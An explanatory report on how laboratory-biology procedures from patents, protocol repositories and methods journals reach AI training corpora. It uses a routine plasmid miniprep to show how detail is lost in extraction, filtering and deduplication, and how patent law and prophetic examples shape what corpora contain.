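# Patents, Protocol Repositories and Laboratory Videos as Sources of Biological Methods in AI Training Data

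## What a step-by-step method is and how it reaches a training corpus

Developers train a large language model on a very large collection of documents, the training corpus, adjusting the model until it predicts each next token well. A token is a piece of text that averages roughly four characters in English. Most of a corpus states facts or opinions. Some of it is procedural text, which tells the reader how to do something, and a small part of that concerns laboratory biology, such as how to grow yeast or extract DNA from a bacterium. A protocol is a written laboratory procedure with materials, quantities, conditions and ordered steps.

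Such instructions appear across the web, but four kinds of source each hold many of them. Patents must by law explain how to make and use the inventions they describe. Protocol repositories let scientists post procedures for others to copy and adapt. The best known, protocols.io, already held more than 9,000 public protocols when *BioPlanner* (O'Donoghue, Shtedritski and colleagues, 2023) drew on it. Methods journals publish procedures as articles, and Bio-protocol's *Aims & Scope* limits that journal to methods that research papers describe in too little detail for a novice to follow with little supervision. Laboratory videos show scientists working at the bench, and speech recognition can turn the narration into text. A source's effect on what a model learns depends on how detailed its methods are, how easily a developer can access and copy them, and what share of the corpus's biological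 methods they make up.

### Knowing that and knowing how

Almost all of this text describes ordinary, useful research. Students learn from it, and laboratories that develop medicines depend on it. People who worry about the misuse of biology still pay attention to it because it explains how to do something, not only that it is possible. Someone can read in a news story that scientists moved a gene from one bacterium to another and still have no idea how to do it.

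The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a government-backed expert assessment, lists detailed instructions and help with laboratory errors among the things that could lower the barrier for people without training. Some experts point out that a novice would still need equipment and regulated materials, and would have to carry out complex procedures by hand. The same instructions and help also serve medical research, so a developer who removed them would lose some of that benefit.

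Some of what a good experimenter knows is never written down. *The cultural transmission of tacit knowledge* opens with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's starting point, that "we can know more than we can tell". In a laboratory, tacit knowledge is the skill people pick up by working next to someone who has it. *Negotiating the dynamics of uncomfortable knowledge* argues that assessments of biological threats neglect tacit knowledge because they concentrate on access to materials and publications.

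In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether language models help novices do laboratory work. They gave 153 people with minimal laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt five tasks without a teacher or written protocol. All of them could search the internet, and half could also use the leading language models of mid-2025, which scored very well on written biology tests. Only 5.2% of those with models and 6.6% of those without finished the core sequence of tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The group with models tended to get further through the intermediate steps. A pooled estimate put its success rate on a typical task at about 1.4 times the other group's, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a disadvantage) to 2.62. Both groups rated YouTube their most helpful resource. Models have improved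 a great deal since then, so these results are a poor guide to what a novice could do with one now. They are better evidence that a model's high score on a written test does not automatically translate into success in the laboratory.

### The detail checklist

A corpus can hold only the written part of a method, and authors write down very different amounts of it. O'Donoghue and colleagues observe that a correct description of a technique can take one line or several paragraphs, and that a slight change in the instructions can change the outcome. The 100 protocols they selected from protocols.io averaged 12.5 steps and 641 tokens, less than a printed page. *Using semantics for representing experimental protocols* cites a much longer procedure, with 90 steps, more than 30 reagents and 10 devices.

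In *A guideline for reporting experimental protocols in life sciences*, Giraldo, Garcia and Corcho (2018) list 17 elements that a complete protocol should contain. They reviewed 530 protocols and the author instructions of nine journals, then consulted working scientists on a draft list. One of their examples of bad practice is an instruction to keep samples at "room temperature" until digestion, which gives neither the exact temperature nor the length of the wait.

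Several of the 17 elements, such as the licence and the author's name, do nothing for a person holding a pipette. The detail checklist keeps what that person needs, in seven items:

- materials: organisms, reagents, kits and equipment
- quantities
- conditions, such as temperature, concentration and centrifuge speed
- order of the steps
- timing
- checks of success: how to tell that a step worked
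- troubleshooting: what to do if it did not

The list by Giraldo and colleagues has no separate entry for checks that a procedure has worked, but without such a check a beginner cannot tell a tube of DNA from a tube of water. The nine journals were most lenient about timing and troubleshooting. None required authors to state how long a procedure takes, and only two required troubleshooting advice.

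### One extraction, written twice

A plasmid is a small ring of DNA that bacteria carry alongside their main chromosome. Biologists use plasmids to store and copy genes, and extracting them from a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli* is one of the first techniques students learn. The small-scale version is called a miniprep.

Research papers rarely spend many words on a step-by-step method. In its methods section, *EASY-C*, a paper on yeast chromosomes, begins its description of plasmid purification with "Plasmid DNA was purified from bacterial cultures using the QIAprep Spin Miniprep Kit". The rest of the sentence gives a catalogue number and refers the reader to the manufacturer's handbook. Many papers would stop there, but this one adds a short summary of the steps.

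*Visualizing phosphatidic acid and diacylglycerol at the nuclear envelope in fission yeast* (Foo and Oliferenko, 2025) gives the same procedure in full. The bacteria grow overnight in 3 mL of broth containing an antibiotic that kills cells without the plasmid. A centrifuge packs the cells into a pellet. The researcher suspends the pellet in 250 µL of one solution, breaks the cells open with 250 µL of another, and adds 350 µL of a third that makes the debris clump. After a second spin, the plasmid stays in the liquid, which goes through a small column that binds DNA. Two washes clean the column, and 50 µL of water releases the DNA.

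| Item | One sentence from *EASY-C* | Full protocol by Foo and Oliferenko |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | Kit name and catalogue number | Kit, broth, antibiotic, tubes, centrifuges |
| Quantities | None | Volume for every solution |
| Conditions | None | 37 °C with shaking, spin speeds, antibiotic concentration |
| Order | None | Numbered steps with lettered sub-steps |
| Timing | None | Length of each spin and wait, but no total |
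| Checks of success | None | DNA concentration, expected bands on a gel, sequencing |
| Troubleshooting | None | None in the miniprep steps |

The short version leaves out six items and covers the remaining one only by naming a kit. This works in a research paper because its readers have the kit and its handbook. A model trained on that sentence can learn the missing steps only from another document.

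Even the long version omits details that other papers include. *RNA In Situ Hybridization for Detecting Gene Expression Patterns*, a fruit-fly methods paper that includes the same miniprep, gives a total time of 40 minutes and marks a point where the work can safely pause. *A new device-mediated miniprep method* supplies a purity check, which is that the DNA should absorb 1.85 to 1.95 times as much ultraviolet light at 260 nanometres as at 280. The written versions also disagree. With kits from the same manufacturer, Foo and Oliferenko invert the tube four to six times after adding the second solution, while the fruit-fly paper prescribes ten. Someone who has done a few minipreps knows that the difference hardly matters if the mixing is gentle, but a newcomer could not learn that from the numbers alone.

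### From publication to training run

Suppose that the full miniprep appears on a journal's website. It still has several stages to pass before a model trains on it.

A developer first has to collect the page containing the method. A crawler, a program that downloads web pages automatically, may find it by following links. Most open corpora start from Common Crawl, a public archive of pages gathered this way. *AICC* (Ma, Qiu and colleagues, 2025) puts the archive at about 300 billion documents in HTML, the code used to write web pages. Developers can also download files in bulk from whoever keeps them. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) used both approaches to build *The Common Pile v0.1*, an eight-terabyte corpus of openly licensed text. They searched 52 snapshots of Common Crawl, about half of those in existence, but took patents from a ready-made Google dataset and biomedical papers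 as structured files from the PubMed Central archive. When a method is lost at this stage, usually all of it is lost. It may be in a supplementary file or behind a subscription, or the site's licence and its instructions to crawlers may keep developers away.

Next, a program called an extractor turns the page into plain text. It discards menus and advertisements and tries to keep the article, but it often removes too much. In the benchmark *WCXB* (2026), two extractors behind major open corpora, Resiliparse and Trafilatura, recovered 74.5% and 69.5% of the passages that a good extraction should contain. Tables, where protocols often list their recipes, are extracted poorly. Li, Gardner and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond a Single Extractor* that a third extractor, jusText, generally drops tables altogether, while Resiliparse sometimes merges columns and Trafilatura can lose the contents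 of cells. They then trained models on mixtures in which a fifth of the text came from pages with data tables. On questions about tables, the model trained on Resiliparse's output scored 11.9%, against 3.7% for Trafilatura and 1.6% for jusText. A model trained without those pages scored 1.1%, so the pages helped little when jusText extracted them.

In a plain-text conversion of the miniprep chapter, the letters of the sub-steps are gone, but the instruction "Repeat steps h-j again" remains. A reader can count to the eighth sub-step and work out that it means the wash. The recipe for the enzyme mixture used to check the plasmid can't be recovered from the text, because it was in a table that the conversion dropped. The text mentions the mixture and then goes straight to dividing it into 13 µL portions. Pictures are lost too, along with any step that only a picture explained.

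Errors in units are harder to notice. The online text of *Harmonious genetic combinations rewire regulatory networks and flip gene essentiality* gives a miniprep yield of more than 10 mg of DNA from 1.5 ml of culture. The true figure must be in micrograms, a thousand times less. The same passage prints microlitres correctly, so the error may have been in the manuscript rather than introduced by the software, but a model trained on the passage gets the wrong number in either case.

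After extraction, developers filter the text. Kandpal and colleagues removed text that was not in English and documents whose words were too improbable by the standard of general English. The second rule is meant to remove garbled scans, but a page dense with buffer names and catalogue numbers is also improbable, so the rule may well have removed some protocols. They also deleted boilerplate such as page numbers, and a careless rule for doing this can delete step numbers too. Some developers add a filter for hazardous biology.

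Many corpus builders also score web pages for quality and keep only the best. The pipeline that Li and colleagues studied keeps about the top 11%, and the score depends on the text the extractor produces. When they ran the same crawl through three extractors, 61% of the pages kept were kept under only one of them. For about a quarter of the websites they examined, a single extractor accounted for at least 60% of the pages kept. A protocol site could therefore be well represented in one corpus and poorly represented in another just because the two were built with different extractors.

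The next step is deduplication, the removal of repeated text, because repetition can harm a model's performance and makes it more likely to memorise passages. Kandpal and colleagues treated two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90% of their 20-grams, which are runs of 20 consecutive words or similar units. A protocol of 500 words, about the average length on protocols.io, contains 481 such runs. Changing one number alters at most 20 of them, or 4%, and changing two numbers far apart alters at most 40, or 8%. Both revisions still count as duplicates, so deduplication can remove a version with a corrected temperature and keep the mistaken original if the program processed the original first. But comparing whole documents leaves in nearly all copies of a routine method like the miniprep, because they appear within thousands of otherwise different papers.

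The last step is setting the mixture weight, the share of training that a developer gives to each source by repeating or sampling its text. Kandpal and colleagues trained small trial models on their larger sources one at a time, then raised the weight of those that produced good models and lowered the rest. They assumed that small sources were of high quality and set them to repeat six times over a run of a trillion tokens. These weights matter for protocols, which are few and short. A collection of 100 million tokens makes up 0.01% of such a run if each document appears once, and 0.06% if each appears six times. If a source is weighted below one full pass, some of its documents are never used in training, even though a search of the finished corpus will find them.

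## How much laboratory detail a biotechnology patent contains

A patent lets an inventor stop other people from using an invention, usually for 20 years from the filing date. In exchange, the inventor has to publish an explanation of how to make and use it. Journals often let authors shrink a procedure to one line, but a patent office can refuse an application that explains too little, and a court can later invalidate the patent. Patents therefore tend to give a lot of detail about whatever is new and very little about everything else.

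### Where the procedures are

Patents follow a standard layout. The background describes earlier work and its shortcomings, and the summary states the invention in broad terms. The detailed description gives materials, methods and possible variations, and often ends with numbered examples, each describing an experiment. These parts make up the specification. The claims are numbered sentences that define what the owner can stop others from doing.

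Almost all the usable procedure in a patent is in the detailed description, which is also the longest part. *The Harvard USPTO Patent Dataset* (Suzgun, Melas-Kyriazi and colleagues, 2022) covers 4.5 million applications filed at the United States Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) between 2004 and 2018. Descriptions averaged 11,856 tokens, compared with 1,272 for the claims, 918 for the summary and 627 for the background. The average description was about eighteen times as long as the average protocol that O'Donoghue and colleagues took from protocols.io. However, the patent figures cover every field of technology, and much of a description isn't procedure. A drafter who wants wide protection may spend pages listing alternatives, such as every kind of cell that could host a gene.

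Biology and chemistry patents give most of their laboratory steps in the examples. Chemical patents began to describe experiments in the early twentieth century because a drawing of a molecule, unlike a drawing of a machine, doesn't show how to make it. *Prophetic Patents* (Freilich, 2019) used a program to find the examples in US chemistry and biology patents granted between 1976 and May 2017. About 48% of the 1.16 million patents had a separate examples section, with an average of eleven examples each. Some of the others describe experiments elsewhere in the text, where the program could not identify them.

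The remaining parts of a patent help less. A claim to a way of extracting plasmids might list breaking the cells open, binding the DNA to a column and washing it with 60 to 90% ethanol. This gives the order of the steps and a range for the ethanol concentration, but not the exact value to use. Biotechnology patents often also have a sequence listing, which gives the exact sequences of the DNA and proteins the invention involves but contains no steps. The USPTO's *Disclosure*, a chapter of the manual for patent examiners, requires the listing to start on its own page or come as a separate file.

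### The law behind the detail

Under US patent law (35 U.S.C. 112(a)), an application must show that the inventor had the invention on the filing date (written description) and describe it well enough for a skilled person to make and use it (enablement). It must also disclose the best way the inventor knew of carrying out the invention (best mode).

The enablement requirement is the main reason patents contain procedures. The applicant may leave some trial and error to the reader, but not "undue experimentation". According to USPTO's *The Enablement Requirement*, another chapter of the manual, an examiner weighs eight factors from a 1988 case, *In re Wands*. They include the breadth of the claims, the predictability of the field, the amount of guidance and the existence of working examples, which are experiments that someone actually carried out. Biology counts as unpredictable because a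 small change to a protein can ruin its function, so a patent on a protein generally needs more experimental support than a patent on a hinge. The applicants in *Wands*, who had claimed methods that used antibodies in a diagnostic test, still won, partly because the court found that the techniques for obtaining such antibodies were well known.

The statute and the patent examiners' manual still require inventors to disclose the best mode of carrying out their invention, such as the particular buffer or temperature that worked best for them. But since the America Invents Act of 2011, a court can no longer invalidate a patent because the inventor hid the best mode, and an examiner can hardly tell which version an inventor prefers. An applicant can therefore describe a version that works and withhold a better one at much less risk than before.

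How much detail a patent must contain depends on how much it claims, as the US Supreme Court confirmed in *Amgen v. Sanofi* (2023). Amgen had patented antibodies that attach to the protein PCSK9 and so help the body clear cholesterol. The patents gave the amino acid sequences of 26 antibodies but claimed every antibody that did the same job, which on the evidence could mean millions. They also explained how to look for more by making candidates and testing each one. The Court held that this was not enough, because "the more one claims, the more one must enable". An applicant doesn't have to describe every member of a class, and a few examples may be enough if the patent also identifies a shared quality that makes the whole class work.

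An applicant can respond to *Amgen* by running and reporting more experiments, but claiming less is cheaper and requires no extra text. The USPTO still has examiners apply the *Wands* factors in every field, so the ruling probably adds little laboratory detail to an ordinary biotechnology patent. The case also shows that a passage can look like a protocol but only tell the reader how to begin a search.

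European law is similar. Article 83 of the European Patent Convention requires an application to disclose the invention clearly and completely enough for a skilled person to carry it out, but the convention does not require applicants to disclose the best mode. Inf'OGM, a French organisation that monitors genetically modified organisms, describes a case about a protocol for producing an antibody. The European Patent Office (EPO) accepted that a single hypothetical example could in theory be sufficient, but the owner lost the patent because it could not show that its example was sufficient.

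### What an applicant can leave out

All these rules use a skilled reader as the standard, which accounts for much of the missing detail. The USPTO tells examiners that a patent doesn't have to explain what people in the field already know, and should preferably leave it out. A patent on a new enzyme can therefore deal with plasmid extraction in one sentence by naming a kit or citing a laboratory manual. An applicant can also incorporate another document by reference, which makes it legally part of the patent without reproducing its text. The applicant also doesn't have to describe a version of the invention that is good enough to sell.

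Ranges can also make the method hard to follow. A drafter may write that cells grow at 20 to 45 °C, preferably 30 to 40 °C and most preferably 37 °C, because a claim limited to 37 °C would let a competitor avoid infringement by working at 36 °C. The most preferred value is the useful one for someone following the method. If the drafter gives only the widest range, a beginner cannot tell that the method may work badly at either end or that the inventor may never have tried those temperatures.

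Sometimes the material missing from a patent is a living organism, such as a bacterium found by screening thousands of soil samples, which no written description can supply. The inventor can deposit a sample in a recognised culture collection and print its accession number in the patent. Under the Budapest Treaty of 1977, one deposit serves for patents in all member countries, and once a US patent issues, the public can request samples. A laboratory can then obtain the strain and do the work, but a model trained on the text has only the collection's name and the accession number in place of the strain.

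Applicants also gain from saying little, because competitors can learn from whatever they disclose. Vague wording may also broaden a patent's claims, and Suzgun and colleagues note that some applicants write ambiguously on purpose for this reason. Wu, Bao and colleagues (2025) go further and describe patents as strategically obfuscated in *The Missing vs. Unused Knowledge Hypothesis for Language Model Bottlenecks*. They found that a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, was consistently worse at predicting the words of 4,000 patents than those of 4,000 research papers. All the papers came from computer science, so the size of the gap may be different in biology. Legal phrasing and rare technical terms would also make patents harder to predict, so the result doesn't necessarily mean that patents are less informative.

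Patent applicants have even less reason to include troubleshooting advice. Seymore, a legal scholar, points out that a patent has to explain how to make and use an invention but not how or why it works. Someone who has only the recipe, and doesn't know why the third miniprep solution makes debris clump, can't easily guess what went wrong when it doesn't and can do little except start again.

### The same extraction in two patents

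Two patents could describe the plasmid extraction very differently. The first might cover a new laundry enzyme, which the inventors produce in a harmless laboratory strain of *E. coli*. Its entire description of the extraction might read: "Plasmid DNA was isolated with a commercial miniprep kit according to the manufacturer's instructions."

In a hypothetical patent on a better washing solution for minipreps, the DNA extraction demonstrates the invention, so the inventors have a reason to describe it. Their example names the strain, DH5α, and starts from 3 mL of overnight culture. It uses 250 µL of the first solution, 250 µL of the second and 350 µL of the third, then two washes with 500 µL of the new solution, which is 80% ethanol. Each spin lasts one minute, and 50 µL of water releases the DNA. The example reports a yield of 9 µg, against 6 µg with an ordinary washing solution, and a purity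 ratio of 1.88.

| Item | Laundry-enzyme patent | Washing-solution patent |
|---|---|---|
| Materials | An unnamed kit | Strain, solutions and column, with the recipe for the new wash |
| Quantities | None | Volume for every solution |
| Conditions | None | Ethanol content, but no spin speeds or growth temperature |
| Order | None | Full sequence |
| Timing | None | Overnight growth and length of each spin, but no total |
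| Checks of success | None | Yield and purity, compared with an ordinary wash |
| Troubleshooting | None | None |

The washing-solution patent does about as well on the detail checklist as the full protocol by Foo and Oliferenko. It leaves out the spin speeds because a skilled reader knows them, but it includes a direct comparison with the ordinary method, which the inventors need to show an improvement. Such comparisons are among the more useful parts of a patent. But for routine techniques, the short version is probably far more common, since many inventors extract plasmids and very few invent a new way to do it. Repositories and methods journals are better places to look for the long version because their contributors write to teach a procedure.

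### Experiments that nobody has run

US law allows prophetic examples, which describe experiments that the inventor has only predicted. These can include quantities, conditions and results, just as working examples do, so a high score on the checklist doesn't mean that the experiment took place. The washing-solution inventors could have written their example without doing the experiment.

Readers are supposed to tell working examples from prophetic ones by verb tense. The column "yielded" 9 µg in a working example, but "yields" or "will yield" 9 µg in a prophetic one. In *Properly Presenting Prophetic and Working Examples in a Patent Application* (2021), the USPTO reminded applicants of this rule, recommended labelling prophetic examples or keeping them separate, and warned that knowingly claiming to have run an experiment that never happened is fraud. Freilich recounts that in 1981 the office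 barred prophetic examples from including results, after a judge criticised the practice, and dropped the ban nine months later.

Lawyers use prophetic examples to get wider protection than the laboratory work alone would support. For *Science Fiction* (2019), Freilich and Ouellette interviewed 26 people who draft chemistry and biology patents. In a typical case, an inventor has made a protein and expects it to keep working after a few changes to its amino acids, but has no time or money to test each version before filing. The drafter then writes up the predictions as if they were experiments. The drafters agreed that patents would be just as strong if the examples were openly labelled as predictions. Some saw an advantage in leaving the label off, because investors might mistake the predictions for data.

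Freilich's program used the tense rule to sort all the examples it found. It classed 17% of the roughly 6.1 million examples in granted patents as prophetic. Of the patents with examples, 24% had both working and prophetic ones, and another 6% had only prophetic ones. A patent agent checked 100 examples and found nine mistakes. Six prophetic examples had been classed as working, and three working examples as prophetic. If that small sample is typical, the true share of prophetic examples is nearer 20%. At the same error rate, a developer who used such a program to remove prophetic examples from a corpus would find that about one in fourteen of those left were still prophetic.

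Freilich read 1,000 prophetic examples and found detailed results, usually numbers, in 41% and vaguer results in 17%. The other 42% gave only a procedure or a list of ingredients. Freilich did not test whether the predicted results were right, but offers some indirect evidence that many are not. Owners were more likely to abandon patents with more prophetic examples, perhaps in some cases because the experiment later failed. Owners can also abandon patents for many commercial reasons, so this is weak evidence about any particular procedure.

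Scientists seem to miss that some patent examples are prophetic, meaning that they describe hypothetical work. For each of 100 patents that contained only prophetic examples, Freilich examined one scientific publication that cited it. Ninety-nine of the citations did not make clear that the work was hypothetical, and the one that did came from a scientist with 34 patents and applications. One of the 99 cited a patent for a reaction that "has been carried out". Some of the others may have been harmless, since an author can point to a proposed method without believing that anyone has tried it.

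Tense is also a poor guide to whether an experiment was done outside recent American patents. Freilich and Ouellette illustrate the practice with a chemical synthesis in the present tense that reports 1.8 g of product melting at 183 to 184 °C. That patent issued in 1976, five years before the office wrote the tense rule into its manual, so its drafter may have preferred the present tense for real work. Translation adds another problem because Chinese verbs do not change with tense, and according to IPWatchdog (2021), a website about patent law, Indian and Chinese law do not distinguish prophetic from working examples. Tables have no verbs to inspect, and US patent judges assume that bare numbers are real. If an extractor separates a table from the prophetic example around it, nothing remains to show that the results are hypothetical.

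A large model might learn from US patents that the present tense marks a predicted example and the past tense marks one that was carried out, since US patents follow this convention fairly regularly. But written protocols also use the present tense or plain commands, usually for procedures that work, and a summary of a patent may change "yields" to "yielded" without anyone noticing. A model that misses the distinction mainly loses reliable ways to check whether a procedure succeeded. The predicted steps may be sound, particularly when they copy a working example with one ingredient changed. An invented yield is worse, because a beginner who doesn't match it may look for a mistake in good work. A corpus builder could reduce the risk by labeling each example before training, though the labels would be only as reliable as the method used to sort the examples.

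### What researchers get from patents

Lisa Larrimore Ouellette, a law professor with a doctorate in physics, surveyed 211 nanotechnology researchers about patents and summarised the results in IPWatchdog (2013). She found that 64% had read patents, and that 60% of those who read them for scientific information found useful technical content. Only 38% of patent readers thought the patents they had read were reproducible.

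Some respondents had found recipes that appeared nowhere else in the literature. One trusted patents more than papers, saying that academics "purposely remove essential steps". Ouellette and some former colleagues then examined several nanotechnology patents. They found useful information that the scientific papers did not contain, but many of the patents lacked details that the group thought necessary to reproduce the invention. The survey answers and the group's judgement are both opinions, since nobody tested the methods in a laboratory.

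Patents may be more useful in biology than in nanotechnology. In a later survey by Ouellette, cited by Freilich, 91% of industry scientists and 78% of academic scientists read patents, and researchers in biotechnology and chemistry turned to them for technical information more than those in other fields. Scientists may read patents without relying on them at the bench, however. In an undated EPO survey, 70% of participating innovators used patent information, most of all in applied research and prototyping and least in fundamental research. People doing applied research and prototyping are already building a product, and they probably have the routine skills that a patent leaves out.

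Patent offices do little to catch methods that don't work. Freilich read the files of 100 patents that had only prophetic examples and had met an objection about enablement or usefulness, and found no mention that the experiments were hypothetical. Ouellette and Reinecke (2026), in *Examining Patent Disclosures*, find that examiners concentrate on whether an invention is new and rarely ask whether the instructions are usable or the data sound. They blame time pressure, limited training and weak incentives. Reviewers of scientific papers raise flawed methods and faulty analysis far more often. Ouellette and Reinecke also warn that applicants can now use generative AI to produce large numbers of plausible but wrong patents. A model trained on these patents could learn incorrect procedures generated by another model.

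### Security screening before publication

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, the US Patent and Trademark Office screens patent applications and shows those that might affect national security to defence and other agencies. If an agency decides that publication would be harmful, the office orders the inventor to keep the invention secret and withholds the patent. An order lasts for up to a year, and the government can renew it any number of times.

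Few applications receive such an order. Figures that the USPTO released to the Federation of American Scientists, a research and advocacy group, show about 6,000 orders in force in the early 2020s, many of them decades old, and around a hundred new ones in a typical year. The office received more than 650,000 filings in fiscal 2020, according to Suzgun and colleagues, so roughly one filing in 6,500 receives a new order. The totals do not show how many of the orders concern biology.

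The screening is also a poor guide to how much practical help a document gives, because agencies assess whether disclosure would damage national security, not whether a novice could follow the steps. A secrecy order may come too late if the inventor has already described the work in a journal. The office publishes almost all other applications in full 18 months after the earliest filing date, usually before an examiner has decided whether to grant the patent. Rejected applications therefore become public too, including those rejected for explaining too little.

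## How patent text enters training corpora and how much of it there is

Once a patent office has published an application, anyone can copy the text. Developers get it through web crawls or bulk downloads. A crawler may save pages from websites that display patents, often without anyone having decided to collect patents. This yields a small, haphazard sample, which then goes through filters meant for ordinary web pages. Developers can also download the files in which the US patent office or Google distributes patents by the million. These files can supply nearly every US patent of the past half-century, and the developer then chooses which parts to keep and how heavily to train on them.

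### Patents from web crawls

The best evidence on crawled patents comes from C4, a corpus that Google researchers made by filtering Common Crawl's April 2019 snapshot. In *Documenting the English Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found that Google Patents, a free search site with the full text of patents from around the world, contributed more tokens than any other website. English Wikipedia came second, and another patent site was in the top ten.

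Google Patents ranks first among the websites in C4, but C4 has 365 million pages, so a website can lead with a very small share of the text. Dodge and colleagues' counts for each patent office add up to about 90,700 documents from Google Patents. In the Harvard dataset of US applications, the description, claims, summary and background together average about 14,700 tokens. At that length, the patents in C4 would come to about 1.3 billion tokens, less than 1% of the corpus's 156 billion. They are also a small sample of all patents. About 70,500 of them are American, while the bulk collection that Kandpal and colleagues used for the Common Pile has 20.3 million US documents, nearly 290 times as many.

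The other 22% came from foreign and international offices, led by the European Patent Office (4,583), Japan (4,554) and China (2,283). Google machine-translates patents that have no English text. Just over a tenth of the patents in C4 came from offices that require a language other than English, such as Japanese or Korean. Dodge and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on translated documents, because applicants can sometimes file an English version as well. But that count excludes the European Patent Office, which accepts French and German, and the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO), which takes international applications in many languages. One of the audit's examples of a text originally in German is a WIPO document. Counting every patent from those two offices as a translation would raise the share to about 18%, so the real figure could be somewhat above or below a tenth.

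Many older patents exist only as scanned pages, which software has to convert into text. For some foreign patents, a second program then translates that text, including any errors in it. Small errors can matter a great deal in a laboratory method. For example, if the software reads a degree sign as a zero, 37 °C becomes 370 C, and the translation program is unlikely to correct it.

Another C4 filter deletes every line that has fewer than three words or does not end in sentence-ending punctuation, such as a full stop. This removes menus and buttons from web pages, but patents contain many useful lines of this kind. A claim to a plasmid extraction might put each step on its own line and end all but the last with a semicolon. The filter would then delete the steps for breaking the cells open and binding the DNA, and keep only the final wash. It would also delete most rows of a table of solutions.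 It can remove a heading such as "Prophetic Example 3", even when that is the only label showing that nobody has run the experiment. Ordinary paragraphs survive, and most examples in patents are written as paragraphs, so much of the procedure probably remains.

Another filter discards any page that contains a word from a blocklist of obscene and sexual terms. The list includes "sex", so the filter could discard a patent because one experiment mentions the sex of the mice. Longer documents are more likely to contain a listed word. Dodge and colleagues also released a version of C4 made without the blocklist, which is larger by about 30 million pages and 42 billion tokens. The discarded pages therefore averaged about 1,400 tokens, compared with 427 for the pages that were kept. An average patent has more than 14,000 tokens, so it is much more likely to be discarded than an average page from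 either group.

C4 comes from a single snapshot that is now more than seven years old. Later corpora often combine dozens of snapshots and may include more patents, but more websites now restrict crawling. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that terms of service had come to restrict the crawling of 45% of C4. Developers who download patents in bulk avoid this problem because the patent office publishes the files for that purpose.

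### Patents in bulk

The USPTO distributes the full text of patents granted since 1976 as computer files. Gao, Biderman and colleagues (2021) used these files to build one part of *The Pile*, an 825-gibibyte training corpus. Their converter had to read two formats because the office switched to XML, a standard way of labelling the parts of a document, in 2002. The background section had also moved.

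Other developers start from patent text that someone else has already cleaned. Kandpal and colleagues took US patents and published applications from Google Patents Public Data, a collection with documents going back to the eighteenth century. They kept the background, description and claims as separate sections and converted equations into LaTeX, a plain-text notation for mathematics. In *SciTBERT*, Gebhart and Funk (2026) used an April 2026 release from PatentsView, a service that publishes USPTO data for researchers.

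A developer can also collect patents on one subject. *DLT-Corpus* (2026) describes a corpus about blockchains and similar technology. Its patents came from keyword searches of the USPTO's databases, and it includes each patent's full text and the names of its examiners. A developer building a model to help in teaching laboratories could search for patents on plasmid extraction in the same way, without crawling the web.

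Bulk files avoid several of the problems that crawling creates. They have no menus or advertisements for an extractor to confuse with the patent text, and they label the parts of each patent, so a developer can keep the description and drop the claims, or the reverse. They also include dates and subject codes. However, the text still lacks the drawings, and patents from before 1976 still depend on scans.

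### Copyright

A patent places no limit on copying the document that describes the invention, which is a matter for copyright law.

Kandpal and colleagues include US patents because, they say, the government releases them into the public domain as its own works. Their conclusion is largely right, but the reason is a little imprecise, since US law denies copyright to works that federal employees write as part of their jobs, and patents are written by applicants and their lawyers. The USPTO says the text and drawings of a patent are typically free of copyright restrictions, with limited exceptions. Under its rules (37 CFR 1.71), an applicant can mark part of the specification with a copyright notice, but must then include a statement that lets anyone reproduce the patent as it appears in the office's records and reserves all other rights to the owner. It is unclear whether that permission extends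 to training a language model.

The exception probably matters little for laboratory methods. Applicants have most reason to use the notice for computer code. And copyright can protect the wording of a procedure but not the procedure itself, so a developer worried about a marked passage could have it reworded.

The choices of cautious developers also suggest that the legal risk of using patents is low. *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) describes a corpus designed to minimise legal risk. The corpus excludes Wikipedia because its licence requires reusers to credit its contributors and share the result on the same terms. Yet a companion paper, *KL3M Tokenizers* (2025), lists granted US patents among the project's main sources. Patents from PatentsView, though free, come under a Creative Commons licence that requires credit, according to Gebhart and Funk. The rules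 for foreign patents vary by country, so the translated patents in C4 are harder to assess than the American ones.

### Which parts of a patent a corpus keeps

A corpus that contains patents may contain many laboratory methods or very few, because some corpora leave out the detailed description, where nearly all the procedure is.

Gao and colleagues kept only the background sections because they wanted technical writing for non-specialists. Their set contains about 5.9 million backgrounds, totaling 22.9 gibibytes. They gave it two passes, which made it 3.65% of The Pile by size, or about 10 billion tokens. In the Harvard dataset, the background makes up only about 4% of the text in an average application. From a patent on a better washing solution for minipreps, a model trained on this set would learn that ordinary washes leave salt behind or lose DNA, but not the volumes, spins or yield.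 A few complete patents may still have entered The Pile through its large Common Crawl component.

Gebhart and Funk made almost the opposite choice, keeping the claims, detailed description, summary and figure descriptions from published US applications and leaving out the background. Their SciTBERT models are encoders, which turn a document into a list of numbers so that a computer can compare it with other documents. They cannot write out a protocol, but they are useful for finding one, because an encoder can match a question about plasmid yields with a patent that uses different words.

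SciTBERT's patent collection contains surprisingly little text. Gebhart and Funk estimate it at 18.6 billion tokens by 2025. It grew by 3.2 billion tokens between the end of 2013 and the end of 2018, a period for which the Harvard dataset has roughly 300,000 applications a year. That would be about 2,100 tokens per application, but the parts that Gebhart and Funk kept average about 14,000. Truncation may explain the difference, because their models take at most 512 tokens at a time. If they cut each of the four parts off at that length instead of splitting it into pieces, an application would supply at most 2,048 tokens, which is close to 2,100. The corpus would then include the opening of each detailed description but almost none of the examples, which usually come near the end.

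Some models are trained only on patent claims. *Heterogeneous Dependency Graph-Guided Attention for Patent Representation Learning* (2026) presents PHAGE, a model trained on claims from 131,653 US patents filed between 2013 and 2017. Its developers joined each patent's claims and cut the text off after 512 tokens, well under half the average length. Such text gives a model little procedural detail beyond the order of the steps and some broad ranges.

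| Corpus or model | Source of patents | Parts kept | Laboratory procedure |
|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | Web crawl | Whole pages, minus filtered lines | Most prose steps, fewer tables and claims |
| The Pile | USPTO bulk files | Background | Very little |
| Common Pile | Google's bulk data | Whole documents | All that the text contains |
| SciTBERT | PatentsView | Claims, description, summary, figure descriptions | Much or little, depending on how the text was cut |
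| PHAGE | Harvard dataset | First 512 tokens of the claims | Order and ranges |

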